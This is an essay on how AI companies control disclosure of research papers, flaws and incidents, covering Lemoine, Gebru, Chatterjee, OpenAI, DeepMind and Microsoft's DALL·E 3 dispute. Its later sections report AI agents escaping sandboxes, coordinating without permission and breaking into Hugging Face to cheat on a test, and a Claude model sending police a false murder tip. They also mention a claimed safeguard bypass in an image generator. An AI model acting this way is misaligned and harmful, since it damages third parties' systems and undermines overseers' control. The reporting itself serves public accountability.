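### Should the public have been able to check?

People should be free to make some claims even if they turn out to be false. But an engineer who discovers a way to break into a bank's computers has no right to post it online, even though it works. A rule about disclosure also has to apply before anyone knows who is right, so it has to depend on something other than truth, such as how much harm the disclosure would do and whether outsiders could find a mistake in it.

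The transcript does fairly well on both counts. It contained conversations, not the model's code or weights, and Google had already let a vice-president publish similar ones. Outsiders soon noticed the leading questions in it. Before that, the public could not have known whether Google had reviewed the claim properly, since the company owned the product and was the only judge of the complaint. Its confidentiality rules would have applied equally if Lemoine had been right.

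Publicity also had drawbacks. Newspapers in several countries repeated a claim with little evidence behind it, at a time when ethicists were already worried about people mistaking chatbots for humans. The dispute also led Google's executives to drop a public release of LaMDA they had been considering, so people had to wait longer to test it themselves. In August 2022 Google began letting Americans sign up for an app with limited demonstrations of LaMDA. It didn't begin giving the public access to Bard, a general chatbot that ran on LaMDA, until March 2023.

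Google has a stronger case over Lemoine's other disclosures. He let an outsider question an unreleased product at his home, and he handed over internal documents. A company can't keep anything confidential if every employee with a sincere conviction may do the same, and such convictions are sometimes wrong. Google had also listened to Lemoine for months before it put him on leave.

Google could have avoided much of the dispute by inviting a few outside philosophers and psychologists to question LaMDA and publishing the complete logs. The outsiders could have reversed Lemoine's questions and shown how the answers changed. This would have given rivals little they could not already read in Agüera y Arcas's essay. It probably wouldn't have changed Lemoine's mind, because his belief was religious, but readers would not have had to choose between his word and Google's.

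### Why could a vice-president write about LaMDA?

On 9 June, three days after Lemoine's leave began and two days before the Washington Post's story, The Economist published an essay by Agüera y Arcas, one of the executives who had rejected Lemoine's memo. In it, Agüera y Arcas recounted his own conversations with LaMDA, under a headline that described artificial neural networks as "making strides towards consciousness".

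In his longer essay that spring, he had gone further in one respect by printing LaMDA's claim to be conscious. He had asked whether it was a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no inner experience. LaMDA replied that it had "consciousness, feelings, and can experience things for myself as well as any human". A Google executive had therefore made such a statement public before Lemoine published his.

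The two men drew different conclusions from this kind of reply. Agüera y Arcas wrote that the exchange proved nothing, and that the question of when an "it" becomes a "who" could have no objective answer. Lemoine thought LaMDA was already a person and that Google owed it something. A company can tolerate Agüera y Arcas's view much more easily, because it makes the product sound impressive without creating duties towards the product.

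Lemoine also released his transcript without permission, whereas Google presumably approved Agüera y Arcas's essays, since it raised no public objection to them and a vice-president is well placed to get approval. The conversations can't have been much of a secret, and Google's consent seems to have mattered more than their content. But Lemoine had also given documents to a senator's office and brought in a lawyer, and nobody has reported that Agüera y Arcas did anything similar. It is therefore impossible to tell whether Google would have dismissed an engineer who had only posted a few dialogues.

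In February 2022 OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, tweeted that the large language models of the day "may be slightly conscious". After Lemoine's story came out, Miles Brundage, who researched AI governance at OpenAI, called Lemoine's belief "a wake-up call" about how readily people confuse intelligence with consciousness. He did not think OpenAI's communications had contributed to that confusion. The linguist Emily Bender disagreed sharply and implied that companies promoting language models as a path to human-like intelligence shared the blame.

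Agüera y Arcas was still a Google vice-president when Poggio Lab, an MIT research group, interviewed him about his book *What is Intelligence?* (2025), in which he argues that intelligence does not depend on the material it runs on.

### Company reports on model welfare

Some companies now publish their own work on the question Lemoine raised. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 included an assessment of model welfare, meaning whether a model might have experiences or interests that matter morally. Anthropic said it was deeply uncertain whether the model had any. Its researchers studied which tasks the model tended to choose or avoid, and an outside group, Eleos AI Research, interviewed the model. The model's statements about its consciousness changed greatly with the context of the conversation, a weakness critics had also found in Lemoine's interview.

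Anthropic released Opus 4 to customers, so they could ask it their own leading questions and compare the answers. An employee who shares Lemoine's worry can now point to research the company has published. But Anthropic still chooses which tests to run and which results to report, and an employee who sees something troubling in an unreleased model still needs Anthropic's permission to publish the conversation.

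## What happens when a company blocks its own researchers' papers?

AI researchers usually announce their findings by publishing papers, which most companies want to review first. When a company blocks a paper, the public rarely finds out. The best-known disputes, at Google and OpenAI, were about the harms of language models, a contested advance in chip design, and the effect of AI on jobs.

### Who approves a paper, and why they might refuse

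In 2020, Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* revealed details of Google's review process by printing emails from both sides of a dispute. Authors show a draft to colleagues and then submit it for formal review, which Google staff call "pubapprove". Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, wrote that every paper going outside the company needed this review and that reviewers required two weeks. A team from several departments reads the paper and can approve it, ask for changes or reject it. Public relations and policy staff may also comment. Authors then send approved papers to a journal or conference, where independent scientists review them.

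A company may object that a paper would give away a trade secret, help attackers, breach a contract with a partner or embarrass the company. It may also object that the research is poor, which matters because the paper will carry the company's name.

Suppose Ana, the engineer whose model can identify anonymous writers, writes a paper about it. One reviewer objects that she tested only famous authors, and another wants her to wait until after the launch. A reviewer should drop a scientific objection once the author has fixed the fault in the evidence or argument, and Ana can do that here by adding obscure authors. But no experiment will satisfy the reviewer who is worried about the launch, because a commercial objection is about what publication would do to the company, and it often gets stronger if the paper is right.

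Scientific and commercial reasons for blocking a paper are hard to tell apart in practice, because every paper has faults and a reviewer with a commercial motive can nearly always find a real scientific problem to mention. It therefore helps to look at how the company handled the paper as well as what the reviewers wrote. A company with purely scientific doubts would normally let the authors revise, and would apply the same standard to papers that flatter it.

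### Timnit Gebru and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, was well known for a 2018 study in which facial recognition software misidentified dark-skinned women as much as 35% of the time. In 2020 she, four Google colleagues and several outside researchers wrote a paper about the dangers of ever larger language models. They called such models "stochastic parrots", meaning that the models string words together by probability without understanding them.

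"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned about the energy used to train large language models and about racial bias in them. A draft quoted by VentureBeat also called it "inherently risky" to rely on datasets too large to document. Google had a commercial interest in the subject because it was already using a large language model in parts of its search engine (Fortune, 2020).

Gebru described the review in an email to an internal group for women at Google and their allies. She had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it and had sent a draft to more than 30 researchers. For two months, she wrote, the policy staff did nothing except ask her for updates. Then, with about two and a half hours' notice, she was called to a meeting where her manager's manager told her "it has been decided" that she must retract the paper by 27 November. Google would let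 her manager read her the criticisms from a confidential document, but would not tell her who had written them. She sent back a detailed reply with questions, and Google only repeated the order.

Dean, however, wrote in his email that the authors had shared the paper for review only a day before the conference deadline and had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers' comments. He said the reviewers then decided that it "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it left out relevant research. For example, it discussed the environmental impact of large models but not later work that had made them much more efficient, and it raised the problem of bias without covering recent methods for reducing it. Dean added that Google had approved dozens of other papers by Gebru and her Google co-authors.

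Both accounts of the timing could be true, because telling the policy staff about a planned paper is different from giving reviewers the finished text. But Dean also wrote that the paper "was approved for submission", so somebody at Google had apparently approved it before the reviewers objected.

Gebru and Google also disagree about how she left. According to Dean, she wrote that she would leave unless Google met certain conditions, including naming everyone the executives had consulted about the paper. He said Google had accepted her resignation, but Gebru said she had never offered to resign. According to MIT Technology Review (2020), she tweeted that she had asked to negotiate a last date after her holiday, and Google cut off her email account before she got back. The dispute also involved an email in which Gebru had urged colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, saying that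 no leader was ever held accountable for the results. Google reportedly considered this inconsistent with what it expected of a manager.

Dean's criticism of the literature review was scientific and may have been correct. But authors can add missing references in a few days, and Gebru wrote that she was already planning revisions. The conference's reviewers could also have asked for the references. Google instead demanded that the authors withdraw the paper. Academic reviewers are often anonymous too, but authors get their comments in writing and can answer them. Google's handling of the paper therefore looks more like a response to a commercial problem than a scientific one, although neither email proves that anybody objected for commercial reasons.

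More than 1,400 Google employees signed an open letter in protest. Some outside scientists began refusing to review Google's papers, according to VentureBeat (2020). This threatened Google because conferences depend on volunteers to choose papers, and Google contributed more research to AI conferences than anyone else. "Stochastic Parrots" appeared at a conference in March 2021, and the dispute probably brought it many more readers than it would otherwise have had.

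### Satrajit Chatterjee's doubts about an advance

Employees in these disputes usually want to reveal a new ability or warn about a danger. Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager at Google, instead wanted to publish evidence that one of the company's most celebrated advances was less impressive than Google claimed.

In chip design, engineers have to decide where to put a chip's blocks of circuitry before it can go into production. A good arrangement needs less wire, and finding one can take experts weeks. In April 2020 Google researchers released a paper reporting that reinforcement learning had produced "superhuman or comparable" layouts in under six hours. Dean was the most senior author. Chatterjee had a doctorate in computer science, specialising in automated chip design, and part of his job was to find out whether Google could sell the method.

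Most of what is known about the dispute comes from Chatterjee's *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023), a sworn court filing that gives his side. It quotes many internal emails, but he and his lawyers chose them.

In 2020 Chatterjee's team compared Google's reinforcement learning method with commercial software and with simulated annealing, an older technique. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it. To avoid getting stuck, it also accepts some that make the layout worse, but fewer as it goes on. The team found the commercial tools competitive with Google's method, and in October it reported that simulated annealing seemed to beat reinforcement learning reliably.

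Chatterjee also thought Google's earlier comparison with commercial tools had been unfair. Google's researchers had adjusted their own method for each design but had run the rival tools on default settings. More than a third of one tool's runs had failed, possibly because nobody had installed it properly, and the researchers counted these as defeats for the tool. Google's method came first on 13 of 20 designs, but those wins came from eight different versions of the method.

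Entering more versions gives Google more chances to come first, even if its method is no better than the others. Suppose all the methods are equally good, and Google enters eight versions for each design against one run from each of two commercial tools. With eight of the ten entries, Google should come first by chance on about 16 of the 20 designs. It actually came first on 13, fewer than that, although the researchers may not have tried all eight versions on every design.

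At the time, Google was discussing a cloud computing deal worth about $120 million with a chip software company that Chatterjee calls "Company S". One of the lead researchers suggested telling the company that Google's method had compared favourably overall with the company's own tool, but that Google did not want to turn it into a product yet. She expected the company to infer that the advantage was not very large. Chatterjee wanted to say outright that each tool had done better on some designs. In November 2020 he sent several managers a memo disputing that Google's method was better, and in the argument that followed he raised the possibility of fraud.

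Managers disagreed about Chatterjee's conduct. One accused him of undermining colleagues behind their backs. Eli Collins, a vice-president, thought the researchers were excited about early results and had perhaps hyped them, but had not cheated. He also thought Chatterjee's worry about overselling to a partner was reasonable. The managers agreed on a new study to reconcile the results. By March 2021 the study had found that both techniques did about equally well on most designs, but simulated annealing was faster and did better on crowded ones. A member of the original research team reproduced the results.

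In April 2021 Google gave Chatterjee a written warning, accusing him of raising concerns in an unprofessional tone and of making "uncredible claims of fraud and academic misconduct". The warning lowered his performance rating and barred him from promotion that year.

### Google's refusal to publish the critique

Nature published a version of the chip paper in June 2021. Chatterjee says he learned of it only then, and that Google had never put it through pubapprove. He and three colleagues began writing a reply called "Stronger Baselines", with help from outside scientists. They reported that an academic program, RePlAce, produced layouts with 26% better wire length using about 100,000 times less computation. They also found that six hours of simulated annealing beat reinforcement learning, even when the learning system had first trained on the same designs for 48 hours.

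Around 1 November 2021, the researchers asked for permission to publish. Google set up a special committee to decide. The committee's chair and the executive who created it both reported up to Dean, an author of the Nature paper. The executive rejected Chatterjee's request for a more independent committee. On 23 March 2022 the committee refused permission. Chatterjee said he would take the matter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and to the board of its parent company, Alphabet.

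Google then dismissed him. His court filing gives the date as 23 May, but he had already sued on 6 May. Engadget's *Google fires another AI researcher who reportedly challenged findings (updated)*, citing the New York Times, puts the dismissal in March, soon after the refusal. About the dismissal, Google told the newspaper only that it had "terminated" him "with cause", according to Competition Policy International's *Google Fires Another AI Researcher*. Google also said it stood by the Nature results and that the critique had not met its standards for publication.

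If Chatterjee's account is right, Google held the critique to a stricter standard than the paper it criticised. The Nature paper skipped internal review, while "Stronger Baselines" had to satisfy a committee whose chair worked under one of the people being criticised. Nature's reviewers examined the original paper, but Chatterjee believes Google never showed them his team's results. Google could have avoided the conflict of interest by letting a journal judge both papers.

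Google has a better case over the accusation of fraud. Calling a colleague's work fraudulent is much more serious than calling it exaggerated, and managers have to protect people from accusations they can't answer. The emails fit Collins's description of excited researchers overselling early results at least as well as they fit deliberate deceit. Chatterjee also wrote in June 2021 that he and his former manager had already given Company S the gist of their findings, with the team's agreement, so Google had not completely hidden the findings from that company. But none of this was a reason to suppress the paper, because readers could have checked its measurements without deciding whether anyone had been dishonest.

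Another author, Amir Yazdanbakhsh, had removed his name from an earlier report at his manager's request. After the Nature paper came out, he asked Chatterjee to restore his name and wrote that he was afraid of retaliation. Chatterjee alleges that Google later denied Yazdanbakhsh a promotion partly because he had spent too much time on "Stronger Baselines".

Chatterjee sued for wrongful dismissal and for breach of California's whistleblower law. In July 2023 a state judge tentatively rejected Google's request to throw out these claims, according to The Star's *Fired Google AI engineer’s whistleblower lawsuit moves ahead* (2023). The ruling did not decide whose account was true. Even a victory would not have given Chatterjee a right to publish. His lawyers said they were not treating Google's rejection of the paper as retaliation, and based the case on the claim that Google punished him for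 alleging fraud.

### The scientific argument after the dismissal

Somebody leaked an older draft of "Stronger Baselines" after Chatterjee had left. He denies being the source. Outside researchers could then compare the draft with their own tests, but they lacked much of Google's data. In 2023 a scientist who had reviewed the original paper for Nature complained that most of the data was still unavailable and that Google had withheld important parts of the code. In his team's tests, older methods generally did better.

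Dean and the two lead researchers, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, replied in 2024 that this team had not trained the system in advance and had given it far too little computing power. That reply is weaker against "Stronger Baselines", which did train the system in advance. Google has also used the method, now called AlphaChip, to help lay out several generations of its own AI chips. This is good evidence that the method is useful, but not that it beats the best alternatives, which is what Chatterjee disputed.

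The usual arguments for secrecy hardly applied to his critique. It described no dangerous ability, and its comparison with RePlAce used designs that academics had been testing for nearly two decades. Chip designers would probably have found any serious mistake in it after publication. But if the critique was right, Google's refusal to publish it let customers and investors go on overestimating an advance that other researchers may have spent time and money trying to build on.

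### Miles Brundage and OpenAI's economists

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. By then he was advising its leaders on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he gave limits on publishing as one of several reasons. He wrote that the company had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to write about every topic he thought important.

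Brundage had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication rules and still considered some limits reasonable for a company, but for him they had "become too much". He also left because he wanted to be less biased and felt he had finished much of what he had set out to do there, and he couldn't say which reason mattered most. He expected to lose access to some information but gain credibility, because people often dismiss warnings about rapid progress as hype when they come from company staff. His account is good evidence that review at OpenAI had become a burden, but not that OpenAI suppressed any particular finding.

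OpenAI disbanded Brundage's team when he left (Fortune, 2024). The team's economists moved under Aaron Chatterji, OpenAI's first chief economist. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs and a veteran of political damage control. The economists therefore worked under an executive responsible for the company's public standing.

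Tom Cunningham, one of these economists, resigned in September 2025. He had co-written research on how people use ChatGPT. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". WIRED reported the message that December, and eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) repeated WIRED's account. Anonymous sources told WIRED that at least one other member of the team had left. Some also said OpenAI had grown more cautious about publishing bad news, such as evidence of job losses, and preferred findings like its estimate that AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

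In response to Cunningham's departure, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon wrote to staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that it was "not just a research institution". He said that as the leading company putting AI into the world, it was also "expected to take agency for the outcomes". He may have meant that OpenAI should help solve the problems its researchers find, which it could do while publishing everything. But a manager could also take his words as a reason to hold back a study until the company had a solution to announce with it.

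OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits. But a company can publish more papers overall and still hold back the most damaging ones. Neither eWeek nor Gizmodo, however, identifies a study that OpenAI refused to publish, whereas Gebru and Chatterjee each had a finished paper that outsiders could eventually read. If managers steer economists away from a topic before they start work on it, no blocked paper will exist.

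OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”* later described how the economics team chooses its subjects, which include layoffs and the distribution of economic power. The team says it wants to show where AI may cause disruption. OpenAI also brings in part-time economists from universities to lead their own projects. These are good signs, but they don't show whether OpenAI would publish a study that found very large job losses. It could give better evidence by announcing each study's question, method and publication date before anyone knows the result, so that outsiders would notice if a study never appeared.

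### Google DeepMind's embargo

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and nearly every other modern language model. Rivals were free to build on it, and OpenAI did so very successfully. By 2025 a researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, said they could not imagine the lab releasing such a paper "for general use now". The remark comes from a Financial Times report quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

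Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told a newspaper that vetting had become stricter and bureaucracy had grown, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They said DeepMind now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that scientists could not publish papers revealing secrets about Gemini, Google's main AI model.

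An embargo has some advantages over the way Google treated Gebru. Managers can admit that they are protecting a lead over competitors without finding fault with the research, and authors know when the delay will end. The outcome is harder to predict when researchers must convince several people. If a paper needs approval from four people, and each independently approves 90% of papers, only about 66% of papers will get through. Researchers who expect a long struggle may also drop a paper before anyone has refused it.

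It is unclear whether the six-month embargo still applies in 2026. In August a Google spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that DeepMind would keep its "research autonomy". The spokesperson was responding to claims that Google's California headquarters was taking power from DeepMind's London office, so the promise is weak evidence that DeepMind's own managers will let scientists publish.

By November, DeepMind employees were also contesting contracts that banned them for life from criticising the company. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google replied that it did not apply the ban to former employees and had changed the contracts of new employees, but researchers wanted it to change the old contracts too. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes growing frustration among the London staff. Such a contract strengthens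 publication review, because a scientist whose paper the company has refused may not be free to complain about the refusal.

### What these cases can show

The public knows about Gebru, Chatterjee, Brundage and Cunningham because they all left or lost their jobs, and they or their colleagues talked about it. The public doesn't hear about disputes that end quietly. If a company blocks two papers a year and both authors resign in protest, newspapers will report two scandals there. They will report none at a more secretive company that blocks 200 papers a year if every author accepts the decision.

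The cases therefore don't show how often companies block papers, or whether Google does it more than its rivals. Dean said Google had approved dozens of papers by Gebru and her colleagues, so most reviews may cause no trouble, and companies have published some findings that embarrassed them. To measure the problem, outsiders would need to know how many papers each company's staff submitted for review, how many the company refused or delayed, and why. Even those figures would leave out papers that researchers decided not to write.

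The cases are better evidence of how review can go wrong. Google let people influence decisions about criticism of their own work, and it demanded that the authors withdraw the whole paper over a fixable complaint about missing references. Chatterjee's experience also suggests that a company may resist publishing doubts about its technology as strongly as it protects its secrets. Outsiders who see only the papers a company approves may therefore overestimate its advances as well as underestimate their dangers.

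## Who decides whether the public hears of a flaw or an incident?

A flaw in a product that people already use may do harm while news of it is delayed, whereas a research paper can usually wait a few months without hurting anyone. But announcing the flaw before the company has fixed it can help attackers. The first people to notice a flaw often work for the company that makes or sells the product, so their employer can tell them to keep quiet.

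### Shane Jones and the image generator

In late 2023, Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, was doing research of his own when he found what he believed was a way around some of the safeguards in DALL·E 3. This OpenAI model makes images from written descriptions, and Microsoft used it in its Copilot Designer. Jones reported the weakness to Microsoft, which told him to take it to OpenAI, and he did. On 14 December, about two weeks after finding it, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to suspend DALL·E 3. He wrote that the weakness let people make disturbing, violent images, but he did not explain how.

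Jones told Microsoft about the post himself. He describes what happened next in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), a letter to Microsoft's board with his earlier letters attached. His manager told him that the legal department wanted the post deleted immediately and would email him the reasons. He deleted it and kept asking for an explanation, but the email never came. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board and could have passed the letter on privately. In March 2024 Jones still didn't know whether it had.

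On 30 January 2024 Jones wrote to two US senators, a member of the House of Representatives and the attorney general of Washington State. A week earlier, the news site 404 Media had reported on explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift, allegedly made by a group that shared ways around the safeguards of products like Microsoft's. Jones said this was the type of abuse that had concerned him, but he didn't show that the group had used the weakness he reported. Microsoft and OpenAI both told the news site GeekWire that they had investigated his report and that his technique did not bypass their safety filters.

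By then Jones was complaining about Copilot Designer as a whole. When he typed only "car accident", it produced an image of a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of the car. In February he posted on an internal forum calling for the product's temporary withdrawal, and the post received over 70,000 views. On 6 March he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the chair of the FTC, the US consumer protection agency. If Microsoft would not withdraw the product, he wanted the company to add warnings and change the Android app's rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+".

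CNBC replicated Jones's tests, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). This supports his account of what the product could produce, but doesn't settle the argument about the original weakness. OpenAI had already made part of the problem public in October 2023, when it admitted in its system card for DALL·E 3 that the model sometimes sexualised women without being asked. But few parents read system cards, and Jones wanted the warning in the product itself.

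Microsoft replied that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and appreciated Jones's efforts, O'Brien reported in *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*. The company had publicly described its internal reporting channels as "robust". Jones disagreed, writing that the address for reporting AI problems reached five employees and gave no tracking number. A senior leader of Copilot Designer had told him that the office behind the address did not forward reports about the product to the Copilot Designer team.

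Two days after the March letters, CNBC reported that Microsoft had blocked some of the prompts Jones had complained about, though "car accident" still produced disturbing images. Publicity therefore seems to have prompted changes that three months of internal reports had not. According to Fortune (2024), the FTC confirmed receiving his letter but declined to comment further. The agency has announced no action, and Microsoft never announced the independent investigation Jones had asked for.

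### Why security researchers set deadlines

Jones thought Microsoft should handle AI problems the way it handled ordinary security flaws. Security researchers mostly follow coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the maker privately, gives it time to prepare a fix, and then publishes. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so users can install the fix. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports from finders to makers, allows 45 days.

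A company often has little reason to hurry to fix a flaw, so a fixed deadline for publishing it gives the finder power. Suppose a flaw costs a company's customers $2 million a month and would cost the company $1 million to fix. The company should fix it immediately, but if customers can't tell what is causing their losses, it saves $1 million by doing nothing. If the finder needs the company's permission to publish, the company can delay forever. If the finder will publish after 90 days whatever happens, the company knows when its customers will find out, and it has to persuade the finder if it wants more time.

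Deadlines can also do harm. If a fix takes 60 days and the finder publishes after 30, attackers have a month to use the flaw. A standard deadline at least lets companies plan, and it stops an angry finder from choosing a shorter one during a dispute.

Jones waited about two weeks, far less than Project Zero or CERT would have, but he said publicly only that the weakness existed and kept the method to himself. Since 2025, Project Zero has also named the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details. By that standard, his post was not reckless, although few security researchers would have asked the maker to withdraw the whole product.

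A deadline works only if the finder is free to publish. Project Zero's researchers study other companies' software with their employer's support. Jones had no obligations to OpenAI, but he worked for its close partner, and one instruction from his manager was enough to get the post removed. Ana, the engineer whose model can identify anonymous writers, would be in an even weaker position. Her employer owns the model and hasn't released it, so the company needn't worry that an outsider will find the same thing and publish first.

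### Where deadlines fit AI poorly

Programmers can often fix an ordinary software flaw by changing a few lines of code, but a model's faulty behaviour comes from its training, and the company may be unable to remove it without retraining the model. In October 2023, OpenAI described DALL·E 3's tendency to sexualise women, and Jones was still collecting examples in February 2024. A filter can block one prompt without removing the tendency. A deadline may therefore pass without a fix, although users who know about a fault can at least avoid the product.

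Ana discovered that the model does something difficult very well. That isn't a flaw, so her company may have nothing to fix. The people who need time to prepare are the dissidents who write anonymously, and a warning some months before the model's release would help them more than a deadline that starts with her discovery.

The 90-day disclosure period also can't start until somebody recognises that something is wrong. Even then, it may be too long for an incident, because the victims need to know straight away. A company whose model has broken into someone else's computers, for example, should not wait that long to tell the owner.

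In July 2026, OpenAI's models found previously unknown flaws in another company's software, and OpenAI reported them to the maker, as is customary. But there was no equally settled custom for when to tell the public what its own models had done.

### What OpenAI disclosed about the Hugging Face break-in

During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation, cooperated without permission and broke into several systems, including those of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to cheat on the test. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its investigators made the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July. OpenAI told the public the next day.

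In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and described a more capable, unreleased model. It admitted that it had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and that the models had taken test answers from Hugging Face's database. It called these findings preliminary and did not say how many agents had taken part, when the attack had begun, or whether staff had seen earlier warning signs. Two days later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions and said the company was still investigating, according to Fortune (2026).

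On 28 July, OpenAI added that the models had also used accounts on four other services during the incident. Fortune (2026) compared this seven-bullet-point update with a 23-page report from Hugging Face. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had contributed to that report and was still working on its own.

OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, 36 days after the first statement. It showed that the problem dated back to at least late May, when a team inside OpenAI saw agents using the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company's security team opened an incident on 5 July, made repairs and let testing resume. OpenAI says the leaders handling that incident did not know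 what the other team had seen in May. The report also revealed that the agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems.

Independent investigators from METR and Redwood Research published their findings on the same day. METR's president, Chris Painter, later told a Senate hearing that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, of which roughly 1,200 had exchanged messages and about 700 had helped attack Hugging Face (Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

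Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 2 September that the investigators had six days of supervised access and only material from 26 June to 13 July. Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had allowed them data on only one week. Under either account, they could not check what had happened in May, when OpenAI's staff saw the first signs.

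Blumenthal's letter of 9 September describes nearly 20,000 posts that outside researchers found on an abandoned German website. The agents that wrote them identified themselves as OpenAI's and used the site for weeks. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had learned of this by June and had cut off access. If they were right, OpenAI knew for at least two months that its agents had taken over a public website and did not tell the public. But Blumenthal was passing on the researchers' findings, and a name in an online post is weak proof of who wrote it. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing its records of when it blocked the site.

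### Had similar incidents "been happening for a while"?

Three days after OpenAI's first statement, an anonymous employee told TIME that the break-in looked like a big warning shot to outsiders, but that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while" (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). Models had escaped from sandboxes (isolated test environments) before, and OpenAI had tried to fix each weakness, but the employee thought it was impossible to anticipate everything a creative AI could do.

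The staffer gave no dates, numbers or technical details, so a rival or an attacker could learn almost nothing from the remark. The public couldn't easily assess it either, because a "related" incident might be a harmless escape within OpenAI's network or an attack on another company. The remark already had some support, since on 20 July, the day before its statement on Hugging Face, OpenAI had announced that it had shut down another internal deployment after a model got out of its sandbox. The August report's account of events in May and June then showed that the staffer had been right about escapes. It didn't show any earlier break-ins as serious as the one at Hugging Face, and OpenAI had said in July that it had found none.

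Blumenthal quoted the staffer in his letter and asked OpenAI to list every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation. He also asked:

- which websites the agents had used to coordinate, when OpenAI had found out and why it had not said so;
- whether it had refused METR or Redwood any information;
- when it had told its board's Safety and Security Committee about the breaches.

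He wanted answers by 24 September. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply to him, though it had already answered some other members of Congress. Its 31 August reply to questions from Casar mostly referred him to reports it had already published. Casar complained that the company had withheld the logs he asked for and had mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities" in a footnote without describing or counting them. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* reports that OpenAI also told lawmakers it would monitor its systems more closely.

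Two more senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Van Hollen, made separate requests in September. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans answered that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Hawley objected that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" in the report (Deccan Chronicle). He invited Altman to testify on 30 September and said Altman had declined.

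OpenAI had good reasons to remove some details. Full logs could show attackers how to repeat the break-in and might include private data that the agents had taken. But those reasons don't apply to the number of earlier escapes, which wouldn't help an attacker. Employees who worked on the inquiry may know the number, but they can't publish it without permission.

OpenAI came closest to answering Blumenthal's first question on 16 September. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would track and disclose cases of models acting against their developers' intentions, and OpenAI published six reports from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company also began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems. Such a process might have brought the May observations to the leaders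 who needed them. But the framework is voluntary and OpenAI runs it, so outsiders can't tell whether the six cases were all of the serious ones or a small selection.

### Anthropic and the false murder tip

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, its own account of models misbehaving outside the company. It describes four kinds of behaviour: running commands on other people's servers through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting around restrictions on data, and avoiding the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the effects had been minimal. It had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

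On 18 July the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a page about the case. It submitted a form saying that it might have seen someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in or enter personal data, but had not forbidden it to submit forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

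The website marked Claude's false murder tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to detectives. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on Wednesday 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) describes this as criticism of Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, which could suggest that the company knew all along.

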